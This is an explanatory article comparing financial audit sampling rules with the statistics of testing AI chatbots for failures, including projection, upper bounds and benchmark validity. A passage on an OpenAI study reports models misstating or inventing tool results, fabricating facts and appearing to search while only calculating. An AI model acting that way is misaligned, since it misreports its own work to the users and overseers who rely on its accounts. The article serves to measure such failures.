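# Projecting sample errors and isolating anomalies when AI audit tests find failures

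## How auditors test a sample and what counts as an error

Audit sampling means testing some items in a set of records to reach a conclusion about the whole set. Financial auditors use it throughout their work because most companies have far more invoices, payments and customer balances than an auditor could examine one by one. When a sample contains an error, the auditor has to decide what it means for the items that nobody examined, and auditors have had written rules for this decision for decades. Usually the auditor projects the errors, which means estimating the errors in the whole set from those in the sample. There is a narrow exception for an anomaly, an error that is demonstrably not representative of the others. People who test AI systems face a similar decision when, for example, a chatbot gives a wrong answer in three of three hundred test conversations.

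The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for use across countries, sets out the main rules for audit sampling in International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530). National bodies reissue it under their own names. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, publishes it as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies, has its own standard, *AS 2315*.

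### Why auditors test a part, and how they choose it

An auditor gives an opinion with a reasonable basis, which the PCAOB takes to imply some uncertainty. Sampling is justified when the time and money it saves outweigh the possible harm from a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor has to examine all the data, but this is seldom necessary.

Under ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, an auditor can test all the items, pick specific items to test, or draw a sample.

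Examining every item suits a small set of large items, such as a property company's twelve buildings. Software has extended the method to sets with millions of entries, since a program can compare every payment with every order overnight. The program then flags whatever looks odd, and someone has to decide what to do with a list that may be very long. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), an inventory of open questions about technology in auditing, lists the standards' lack of guidance on testing the outliers that a tool identifies. The board had published non-binding guidance, but some audit regulators objected to it. They argued that an auditor cannot "unsee" the output, and feared that auditors would take the guidance as permission to ignore many flagged items and go back to a sample.

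When auditors pick specific items, they use their knowledge of the business to choose the entries that matter most or look most doubtful. One example in AS 2315 is an item so large that an error in it could by itself reach the limit the auditor has set for the whole account. The auditor examines every such item and keeps it separate from the items subject to sampling. The results apply only to the chosen items and can't be projected to the rest. The equivalent in AI testing is targeted selection, in which testers choose items because they expect them to fail. Its main form is red teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to provoke failures.

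In a sample, every item in the set has a chance of selection. Sampling is most useful when the auditor does not know which items are likely to be wrong. Auditors often combine sampling with choosing specific items. For example, an auditor might examine the ten largest invoices and all those from a suspect supplier, then sample the rest.

### The vocabulary

Two invented cases can illustrate the terms of ISA 530. In the first, a company pays 20,000 supplier invoices in a year, and an employee is supposed to match each one to a purchase order and sign it before payment. An auditor tests 60 of the invoices. In the second, a retailer's chatbot handles 200,000 customer conversations in three months, and it must not offer a refund that the retailer's written policy excludes. A tester reviews 300 of the conversations.

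| Term | Meaning | Invoices | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The whole set of items about which the auditor wants to draw a conclusion | 20,000 paid invoices | 200,000 conversations |
| Sampling unit | One item of the population | One invoice | One conversation |
| Deviation | An instance in which a control was not applied as prescribed | Payment without a signature | An offer of an excluded refund |
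| Tolerable rate | The highest failure rate the auditor will accept, set before testing | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| Sampling risk | The risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a test of the whole population | The 60 invoices happen to include too few unsigned ones | The 300 conversations happen to include too few bad offers |
| Non-sampling risk | The risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason | The auditor accepts a signature from someone with no authority to sign | The reviewer misreads the refund policy |

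The signature on an invoice is an internal control, a step that a company builds into its routine to prevent or catch mistakes. Auditors test controls by counting deviations, such as unsigned invoices. They also test amounts directly, and an error there is a misstatement. If an invoice for €1,000 is recorded at €10,000, the misstatement is €9,000. An unsigned invoice may still be correct, so the PCAOB expects a given rate of deviations to produce a lower rate of misstatements. Similarly, if the chatbot wrongly offers a refund that the customer never claims, the offer costs the retailer nothing, but the tester still counts it as a failure. An AI failure in a pass/fail test is therefore closer to a deviation than to a misstatement. The closest equivalent to a misstatement would be the amount the retailer wrongly paid out.

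Sampling risk is the risk that a sample makes a bad control look good or a good control look bad. Auditors worry most about bad controls that look good, because these can lead them to the wrong opinion. A good control that looks bad usually only creates extra work. A larger sample reduces both risks but not non-sampling risk. An auditor who misreads the documents can examine all 20,000 invoices and still miss the problem. In AI testing, non-sampling risk is the risk of a bad grader, whether a person or another model.

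### The sequence of steps

Paragraphs 6 to 15 of ISA 530 set out the auditor's work in order. To design the sample, the auditor starts with the purpose of the test and the characteristics of the population, and much of the effort goes into deciding what will count as an error. ISA 530 gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm what they owe. If a customer paid just before the confirmation date and the money arrived just after it, the customer will report a lower balance than the books show, but this is not a misstatement. A payment posted to the wrong customer's account may not be a misstatement in this test either, since the total owed stays the same, but it may matter elsewhere in the audit, for instance as a sign of fraud.

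Before reading any conversations, the chatbot's tester has to decide what counts as a failure, including whether an offer counts if the chatbot withdraws it two messages later. A rude reply is not a failure in a test about refunds, though it should still be reported. A tester who leaves such points open until the results are in can raise or lower the failure rate at will. There may also be more than one safeguard, including a filter that checks the chatbot's replies before they reach the customer. When it takes a combination of controls to affect the risk, the PCAOB has the auditor treat them as a single procedure. On that approach, the tester would judge the reply the customer received after filtering.

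Designing a sample also includes checking that the population is complete, because an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. To look for purchases that a company left out of its books, an auditor samples later payments. Similarly, if the chatbot's log omits every conversation that ended with a transfer to a human agent, no sample from that log will show what went wrong in those conversations.

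The auditor then uses a formula or judgment to choose a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. The size depends on the tolerable rate and on how many deviations the auditor expects. AS 2315 gives 5 percent or less as a reasonable tolerable rate when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence about it, and 10 percent or more when the auditor plans to rely on it less or has other tests. These figures suit approvals on invoices, but there is no reason to assume they suit an AI system. At 5 percent, the retailer would accept up to 10,000 bad conversations in three months. Under ISA 530, the auditor will normally not test a control at all if the expected rate of deviation is already unacceptable. For example, if early trials show the chatbot failing in one conversation out of ten, the developer has little to gain from testing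 it against a limit of 1 percent.

The auditor may also divide the population into strata, then sample each stratum and project its errors separately. Invoices might be divided by value, and conversations by language or product.

The auditor then selects the sample. Every sampling unit must have a chance of being selected, and in statistical sampling the auditor must know how large that chance is. Statistical sampling requires both random selection and the use of probability theory to evaluate the results. ISA 530 also allows non-statistical sampling, in which the auditor uses judgment to choose items that are typical of the population. Sample size does not determine which kind it is, so 300 conversations drawn by random number from the full log can support a statistical sample, but a thousand picked by hand cannot.

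The auditor then carries out the test on each item. If the test does not apply to an item, such as a properly voided cheque, the auditor examines a replacement. If the test applies but the auditor cannot carry it out, for example because the company has lost the documents and nothing else will serve as evidence, the item counts as an error. For the chatbot, the tester would replace a conversation that an engineer started to check the connection, but would count a conversation with half its text missing as a failure unless another record shows what the chatbot replied. Testers who drop such failures from the count get a lower failure rate than an auditor would report. When the test concerns amounts, the PCAOB allows the auditor to leave missing items alone if treating them all as misstated would not change the conclusion.

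After finding errors, the auditor must investigate their nature and cause. Several may share a feature, such as a location or a period of time. If all the unsigned invoices came from one warehouse in August, the auditor may test every August invoice from that warehouse. The chatbot's bad offers might likewise all concern gift cards. Causes are easier to establish for the invoices, because a clerk can explain, for example, that a manager was on leave. A chatbot's own account of why it made an offer is weak evidence. The auditor may also argue at this stage that an error is an anomaly, which ISA 530 expects only in "extremely rare circumstances".

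After the investigation, the auditor must project the misstatement amounts found in the sample to the population. Deviations need no further calculation because the rate in the sample is also the projected rate. For example, two unsigned invoices in a sample of 60 give a projected deviation rate of 3.3 percent.

Finally, the auditor evaluates the result and whether the sample provides a reasonable basis for a conclusion. The sample's error rate of 3.3 percent is below the tolerable rate of 5 percent, but 60 invoices could easily contain only two unsigned ones even if the true rate were above 5 percent. The auditor can then ask management to investigate, extend the sample, test a different control, or do more work on the amounts themselves. Similarly, the retailer can review more conversations or test whether staff catch excluded refunds before paying them.

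### Why a chatbot is not an ordinary automated control

Many controls are now automated. Suppose the company replaces its employee with a program that blocks any invoice whose amount differs from the purchase order. Auditors commonly test such a control on very few items because the program makes the same comparison every time. An auditor who sees it block one mismatched invoice and pass one correct invoice learns a good deal about the other 19,998, provided nobody altered the program during the year. The IAASB's *ISA 330* requires tests of controls to produce evidence about how consistently the company applied the control. With fixed software, much of that evidence can come from checking who can change the program.

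A chatbot built on a language model gives no such assurance. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer in one run (one execution of the system on one input) and a wrong answer in the next. Even with the randomness switched off, a small change in the customer's wording can change the answer, and no written rule lets an auditor work out when. If the chatbot makes the bad offer in one relevant conversation out of twenty, a single test conversation will miss the problem 95 percent of the time, and ten will all miss it about 60 percent of the time. One correct result is therefore one observation from a population, like one signed invoice, so testing the chatbot is more like testing the employee than testing the program.

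The IAASB cites a survey, published in April 2024 by the US-based Center for Audit Quality, in which one in three audit partners saw companies in their main sector using or planning to use AI in financial reporting. Draft guidance for a revised ISA 330 covers how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls.

### Which standards are in force

ISA 530 is in force as of October 2026, and its Irish edition dates from October 2022. The Australian counterpart, ASA 530, was last amended in March 2020, and the Australian standard setter listed it as current in October 2025 (AUASB, 2025). AS 2315 is in force in the United States. An amendment that takes effect on December 15, 2026 changes only its paragraph on non-sampling risk, not its rules on projection.

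Larger changes are under way in the standards related to ISA 530. On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) released drafts of three revised standards: ISA 330 on responses to risk, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, which compare figures with what the auditor would expect. Comments on *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) are due by December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final texts for the last quarter of 2027. The board proposes to leave at least 18 months between approval and application, so the new rules would apply from about the middle of 2029.

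The drafts come with conforming amendments, which adjust other standards to match. Two national summaries of these amendments, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) and *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) from XRB, New Zealand's standard setter, both name the two standards on quality management, the standard on the auditor's report and the one on the auditor's overall objectives. Neither mentions ISA 530 or any change to the rules on sampling, projection or anomalies. A summary can omit small changes, though, and ISA 530 may well need an updated cross-reference because it cites a paragraph of ISA 330 by number.

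Auditors must currently test the amounts in every material class of transactions, whatever the risk. The draft of ISA 330 would drop that requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone for risks that are not at the higher end. According to the AUASB, they could do so only where the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level. The deviation rate in a sample could then be the main evidence that the figures are right.

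A revision of ISA 530 does not appear imminent. The agenda for the AUASB's meeting of December 4, 2025 (AUASB, 2025) grouped sampling with inventories and external confirmations as a single item of IAASB business. The March 2026 work plan schedules revisions of the standards on inventories and confirmations for early 2028 but does not mention the one on sampling.

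## Turning failures in a random sample into a rate

The PCAOB illustrates projection with a population of 1,000 items. An auditor picks every twentieth item, for a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Each sampled item represents 20 in the population, so the auditor divides $3,000 by 0.05, the fraction of items sampled, and projects an overstatement of $60,000.

The PCAOB accepts other methods too. The auditor could divide the $3,000 by the share of the recorded value that the sample covers, instead of the share of the items. If the 50 items held 8 percent of the account's value, the projection would be $37,500. This method suits errors that grow with the size of the item, such as a wrong discount percentage, while dividing by the share of the items suits errors that don't, such as a flat delivery fee charged twice.

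The auditor then adds any errors from items examined in full, which need no projection, and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement, which is the equivalent of the tolerable rate for monetary amounts. For a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the PCAOB regards a projection of $10,000 as reasonably safe. A projection close to $50,000 would not be, because the true figure could easily exceed the tolerable amount. Under IAASA's published version of ISA 530, a projection gives a broad view of the scale of the errors but may not be enough to determine an amount to record, so a company would not simply deduct a projected $60,000 from its books.

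In a pass/fail test, the sample's failure rate is the projection. The PCAOB calls it the auditor's best estimate of the population's failure rate, and multiplying it by the population size gives the estimated number of failures. As with amounts, the result depends on how the auditor selected the items. Picking every twentieth item works if the starting point is random and the list has no pattern that repeats at the same interval. If a log lists conversations in a fixed rotation of twenty topics, every twentieth conversation will be about the same topic.

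### The best estimate and the upper bound

A best estimate doesn't include a margin for error. If a sample contains no failures, for example, the best estimate is zero, even though the population may still contain some. The auditor therefore also needs an upper bound, the highest failure rate still consistent with the sample at a stated confidence, here 95 percent.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a random sample of the same size would have a 5 percent chance of containing no more failures than the real one. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* items has no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*np*). This equals 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so when the real sample has no failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the sample size.

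If the sample does contain failures, the auditor can use the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, to find a larger number to put in place of the 3. Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, in *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*, list the factors for zero, one and two errors. They are Dutch mathematicians who took on a question from the Netherlands Court of Audit. Dividing each factor by the sample size gives these bounds:

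| Failures in the sample | Factor | Upper bound, 60 items | Upper bound, 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.75 | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10.5% | 2.1% |

The factors agree with the PCAOB's example, which uses a sample of 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5 percent. If the auditor finds no deviations, the PCAOB says the auditor may accept the sampling risk, and the factors give a bound of exactly 5 percent. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, the PCAOB says the auditor may find the risk too high, and the factors give a bound of at least 10.5 percent. A population with a true rate of 5 percent would produce two or fewer deviations in 60 items about 42 percent of the time.

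The example skips the case of one deviation. If the population's true rate were 5 percent, a sample that size would contain one deviation or none about 19 percent of the time. That is more than the 5 to 10 percent risk that the PCAOB mentions an auditor who thinks in numbers might accept, so one deviation is already too many. An auditor who wants to tolerate one has to plan for it by dividing 4.75, not 3, by the tolerable rate of 5 percent, which gives a sample of 95.

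The same method works for money. In an example from Hendriks and colleagues, an auditor samples 100 individual euros from an account of €1 million, so each sampled euro stands for €10,000. The auditor will accept a total error of at most €40,000. If one sampled euro is wrong, the best estimate of the total error is €10,000, but the upper bound is €47,500, so the auditor can't approve the account on this evidence.

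### Three hundred conversations from a log of a million

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and its owner has set a tolerable failure rate of 1 percent. A tester draws 300 conversations at random from the log, reviews them and finds two failures.

The best estimate of the failure rate is 2 divided by 300, or 0.67 percent. For the whole log, that is about 6,700 failed conversations, below the 10,000 that the owner would accept. The upper bound is 6.3 divided by 300, or 2.1 percent, which is about 21,000 conversations. An auditor would fail the chatbot based on the upper bound, because the sample is meant to give reasonable assurance that the true rate is below 1 percent. Two failures in 300 don't give that assurance, since a sample of that size would contain two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time even if the true rate were exactly 1 percent.

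The sample does not show that the chatbot's failure rate is above 1 percent either. A similar calculation in the other direction gives a lower bound of about 0.12 percent, or 1,200 conversations. A sample that contains a failure can even be evidence for a lower rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypotheses that a model fails on 1 percent of prompts and that it fails on 0.5 percent. One failure in 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about seven, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times.

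A sample of 300 conversations can support a conclusion about a million because, according to ISA 530, the number of items in a large population has little if any effect on the sample size needed. If the log held only 200,000 conversations, the bound would still be 2.1 percent, but that would be 4,200 conversations instead of 21,000. The bound applies to that month's log, and whether the rate holds next month depends on how similar the use is.

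With a sample of 300 and a limit of 1 percent, the chatbot can pass only if the tester finds no failures. Even a chatbot that fails in one conversation out of 500, one-fifth of the limit, would not pass 45 percent of the time. A larger sample would let a chatbot pass with some failures. If the tester kept finding failures at the same 0.67 percent rate, the bound would fall to 1 percent at about 2,550 conversations, 17 of them failures. The tester should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding conversations and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1 percent will pass bad systems more than 5 percent of the time.

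Many AI evaluations use a different formula that assumes estimates follow a normal curve. It works badly for rare failures. For two failures in 300, it gives an upper bound of 1.4 percent instead of 2.1 percent, and for no failures its margin of error is zero, whatever the sample size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated datasets of between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The simulation used true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the formula does worse near the ends of that range. If the true rate is 1 percent, 37 percent of samples of 100 will contain no failures, which gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For two failures in 300, these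 put the upper bound at 2.0 and 2.1 percent, so the chatbot fails with either.

### Projecting within a stratum

A tester who cares about a small group of users may want to divide the log into strata. Say 900,000 of the conversations are in English and 100,000 in Spanish. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 Spanish ones, so the tester draws 150 from each language instead.

Under ISA 530, the results from a stratum can be projected only to the items in that stratum, because no other item had a chance of being in that sample. For example, if the largest 20 percent of items make up 90 percent of an account's value and the auditor samples only those items, the conclusion covers only that 90 percent. The auditor has to test the rest separately or judge it too small to matter. With several strata, the auditor projects each one separately and adds up the results.

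Suppose the tester again finds two failures in 300 conversations. If both are in Spanish, the estimated Spanish failure rate is 1.3 percent, which is about 1,300 conversations, or 0.13 percent of the whole log. If both are in English, the same 1.3 percent applies to 900,000 conversations, which gives 12,000 failures, or 1.2 percent of the log. That is over the limit. A tester who ignored the strata would report 0.67 percent in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

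The upper bounds also need a separate calculation for each language. If both failures are in Spanish, the 150 clean English conversations show only that the English failure rate is probably below 2 percent. That still allows for up to 18,000 English failures, far more than the Spanish sample could account for. To show that the total is below 10,000, the tester would have to review many more English conversations, even though none has failed so far.

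The tester has to choose the strata before seeing the results. Defining a stratum around a failure after finding it is one way of isolating an error, and needs a much stronger justification.

### Failures that differ in harm

A failure rate counts every failure once, however much harm it does. Suppose the two failed conversations in the original sample wrongly promised customers refunds of €20 and €1,500. Projecting the €1,520 total gives about €5.1 million in wrongly promised refunds over the month. If both promises had been for €20, the projection would be about €133,000, but the failure rate would still be 0.67 percent.

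The larger projection rests almost entirely on one conversation. A second sample could easily contain no promise of that size, and the projection would fall by more than nine-tenths. It is also harder to put an upper bound on an amount than on a rate. Auditors can do it because the books limit the size of the error. Hendriks and colleagues treat each sampled euro as either entirely right or entirely wrong, so no euro can be overstated by more than itself. A chatbot's promise has no such limit unless its owner sets one, and without a limit there is no upper bound. If the system can't promise more than €2,000, the upper bound is 21,000 conversations at €2,000 each, or €42 million. That figure is very cautious because it assumes every failure reaches the limit.

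Auditors who expect errors in large items to matter most can also sample by monetary unit, as in the €1 million account. Large items are then more likely to be selected, and the projection has to allow for this.

Many AI failures can't be measured in money. Before the test, a tester can sort these failures by severity and set a tolerable rate for each class. Suppose the second failure had been advice to keep using a recalled heater rather than a refund. With one such failure in 300, the best estimate is 0.33 percent, or about 3,300 conversations, and the upper bound is 1.6 percent. The owner might accept bad refund offers in 1 percent of conversations but dangerous advice in no more than one in 10,000. The chatbot would then fail because even the best estimate exceeds the limit for dangerous advice.

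A limit that low takes a very large sample to pass. Even with no failures, the tester would have to review 30,000 conversations to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, this kind of testing can't provide the evidence at all. If a harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and look for other kinds of evidence. The calculation assumes that testers' prompts provoke the harm no more often than its base rate. Skilled testers can provoke it more often, but their results then no longer give a rate for ordinary use.

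The severity of a failure also matters, whatever the failure rate. According to the PCAOB, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than discovering a mistake. Similarly, an owner who learns that the chatbot recommended a recalled heater should act without waiting for a larger sample.

### Why ten runs of thirty prompts are not 300 items

Testers often have no log to sample from, for example because the system has not been released. They might instead write 30 prompts and run each one ten times, which gives 300 results. If none fails, dividing 3 by 300 to get an upper bound of 1 percent can be misleading, because the results come from only 30 prompts.

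Running the same prompt ten times resembles block selection, which ISA 530 warns against. In block selection, an auditor picks consecutive items, such as all the invoices from one week. Items next to each other tend to be alike, so the tenth adds much less information than the first. Ten runs of the same prompt are even more alike. If the chatbot can state the refund policy for gift cards correctly, it will probably answer the gift card question correctly every time, and the tester learns little about questions outside the test.

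The design effect measures how much information is lost when runs of the same prompt tend to have similar results. If each prompt has *m* runs, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. This correlation is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if all the runs of a prompt have the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items.

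The correlation can be anywhere in this range in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, reports a correlation of 0.258. With 20 runs per prompt, 2,400 runs were worth only 407 independent ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.744. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. For ten runs of 30 prompts, these correlations would give approximately the following:

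| Correlation | Design effect | Independent items | Upper bound if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.258 (*Who Gets Named*) | 3.3 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 0.744 (Zhou and colleagues) | 7.7 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% |

Zhou and colleagues used only one benchmark and a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The correlation would probably be lower at a higher temperature. A tester who finds no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results, because they don't vary. The cautious choice is then to count prompts instead of runs and report 3 divided by 30, or 10 percent.

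*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by the same language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking an AI grader the same question ten times therefore does little to reduce the risk that it is wrong.

Survey statisticians have long used the design effect, but AI researchers often ignored it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out the basic corrections for AI evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The uncertainty in the score then comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the randomness of the answers, and repeated runs reduce only the second part. The tester should average the runs of each question first, then calculate the error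 from the spread of these averages. If questions range evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right, as Miller's example assumes, six runs per question reduce the variance by five-ninths compared with one run, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On that assumption, 30 prompts can never give more precision than 90 independent prompts run once each, however many times the 30 are repeated.

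Miller also applied the correction to tests whose questions come in groups. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, so roughly nine questions gave as much information as one independent question.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that Miller's corrected error bars are also too narrow for small samples, and thirty prompts is a small sample. They prefer Bayesian models that represent the groups directly. Others have built Miller's corrections into software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot of 100 questions with ten runs each, which uses Miller's formula to find when further runs add little. The software library in Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of runs instead of single runs, and the toolkit in *How to Run Statistics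 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) detects repeated runs and adjusts its intervals by default.

Repeated runs can still show whether a failure happens every time or one time in ten. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot to measure the correlation, then spending the money on new problems. In their data, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14 percent.

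The calculation changes if the 30 prompts are the entire population, for example if users can only press one of 30 buttons, each of which sends a fixed text. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty. Each prompt is in effect a stratum, and its ten runs are a sample from it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set they resemble, and recommends a different calculation for each. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

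## Which population an AI failure rate describes

A failure rate, whether for a stratum or a whole sample, applies only to the items that the tester could have drawn. If the 300 conversations with two failures came from the March log, the 0.67 percent is an estimate for March. The owner usually wants to know how the chatbot will do elsewhere, such as in April or in the French shop that opens in June. Those conversations could not have entered the sample, so any statement about them depends on an argument that they resemble the March ones.

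Published AI results often omit the population that a failure rate describes. A claim that a model fails on 3 percent of refund questions may refer to the questions in one test, refund questions in general, the questions customers asked last quarter, or those they will ask next year. A rate that is accurate for one of these populations may be badly wrong for another.

### The items of a benchmark

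A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose the retailer runs its chatbot on all 400 questions of a benchmark about refunds. It has examined the whole population of benchmark questions, so only the randomness of the answers adds uncertainty. The failure rate applies to further runs of those 400 questions by the same system if the answer key is right and the retailer ran each question enough times.

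NIST compared benchmark accuracy, its term for accuracy on a benchmark's own questions, with accuracy on the wider set of questions for 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider set. A buyer choosing between those two would learn which had answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly, but little about which would do better on new ones.

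The narrow rate is enough for some purposes. A developer who edits the chatbot's instructions and reruns the same 400 questions only wants to know whether the edit broke something.

### The wider task behind the benchmark

The rate would carry over to refund questions in general only if the 400 questions were a random draw from all such questions. Nobody has a list of all refund questions to draw from, so people wrote the 400 themselves. The inclusion probability, or the chance that a given question had of entering the sample, is unknown for most questions and zero for any the writers would never have thought of. Miller's corrected error bars treat the questions as a random draw anyway. That assumption makes it possible to calculate a margin of error, but the margin covers only chance variation in the draw, not the effect of the writers' habits.

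The mix of topics alone can change the failure rate several times over. Suppose a chatbot fails on 4 percent of gift card questions and 0.2 percent of all others. If half of the benchmark is about gift cards, its failure rate is 2.1 percent. If gift cards make up 5 percent of what customers ask, the rate in use is 0.39 percent. The same chatbot would exceed a 1 percent limit on the benchmark and be well under it in use.

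Question writers can't easily avoid this by balancing easy and hard questions. For the 22 models that NIST examined, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder than the physics and biology ones, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

A tester who knows the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use, can treat each topic as a stratum and weight its failure rate by its share of real use. This corrects only for recorded features. If every benchmark question is a complete sentence but half the customers write in fragments, reweighting the benchmark results won't give the failure rate on fragments.

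NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark testing. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to extend benchmark results beyond their intended scope. Researchers at Princeton replied with a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents that do worse in use than on benchmarks. Field reports are poor evidence of the size of the gap, since people are more likely to write one when something goes wrong.

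### Logged past use

A tester can sample a log of past conversations much as an auditor samples a book of invoices. The tester has an existing list, can give every conversation a known chance of selection, and can see what the chatbot actually told each customer. The conversations also took place before anyone chose them for testing, so the test can't have influenced them, just as an audit can't influence invoices that a clerk signed months earlier.

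The log may cover more than one system. Suppose the owner replaced the model partway through the quarter. The old version handled 30 percent of the conversations and failed in 2 percent of them, while the new one handled the rest and failed in 0.2 percent. A random sample of the whole log would give a failure rate near 0.74 percent, which is correct for the quarter but describes neither version. The tester should sample each version as a separate stratum.

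A failure rate also depends on the sampling unit. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's logs to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They counted failures per reply instead of per conversation, and found, for example, that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. If conversations averaged ten replies and no conversation contained two such failures, about 2 percent of conversations would have contained one. Anyone comparing these figures with a tolerable rate for conversations would have to convert them first.

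### Future use

A failure rate for future use is always a forecast, because nobody can sample conversations that haven't happened. An auditor who tests a control in September and wants to rely on it until December has a similar problem, and has to find out what changed in between. With a chatbot, the customers, season, products and model may all change.

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the failure rates of new models before release. They took a random sample of user messages from a recent period, kept each conversation up to that message, deleted what followed and had the new model write the next reply. A grader, itself a language model, then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method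 after the model was already in use. Six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies, show the range of results:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
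| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so even a crude forecast would produce a high correlation. A more demanding test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Overall, it did not, since it did better in only 11 of 20 categories and its average score was no better. Its advantage appeared where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where that happened.

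An error of this size matters more than the margin of sampling error. If the retailer forecasts a failure rate of 0.5 percent and the forecast may be too low by a factor of five, the real rate could be 2.5 percent, no matter how many conversations the forecast was based on. To allow for that error under a limit of 1 percent, the retailer would need a forecast below about 0.2 percent.

A rate can also drift without a new model. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. They suggest using the most recent traffic instead of a long historical window. For the retailer, this is a reason not to forecast the January returns season from a sample of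 last summer's conversations.

### What has to hold for a rate to carry over

A failure rate from a sample applies to a population when five conditions hold: (1) the population has a defined list to draw from, (2) the tester selects from that list at random, (3) the tested system has the same model version, prompts, tools and safeguards as the one in use, (4) the grader is reliable, and (5) the system behaves the same way under test as it does otherwise. The OpenAI study includes examples of each of the first three conditions failing.

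A sampling list can leave out much of the relevant population. The OpenAI sample excluded Enterprise customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and all users who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered part of the traffic. A law firm that uploads contracts to an Enterprise account can't learn its own failure rate from them, because none of its conversations could have entered the sample.

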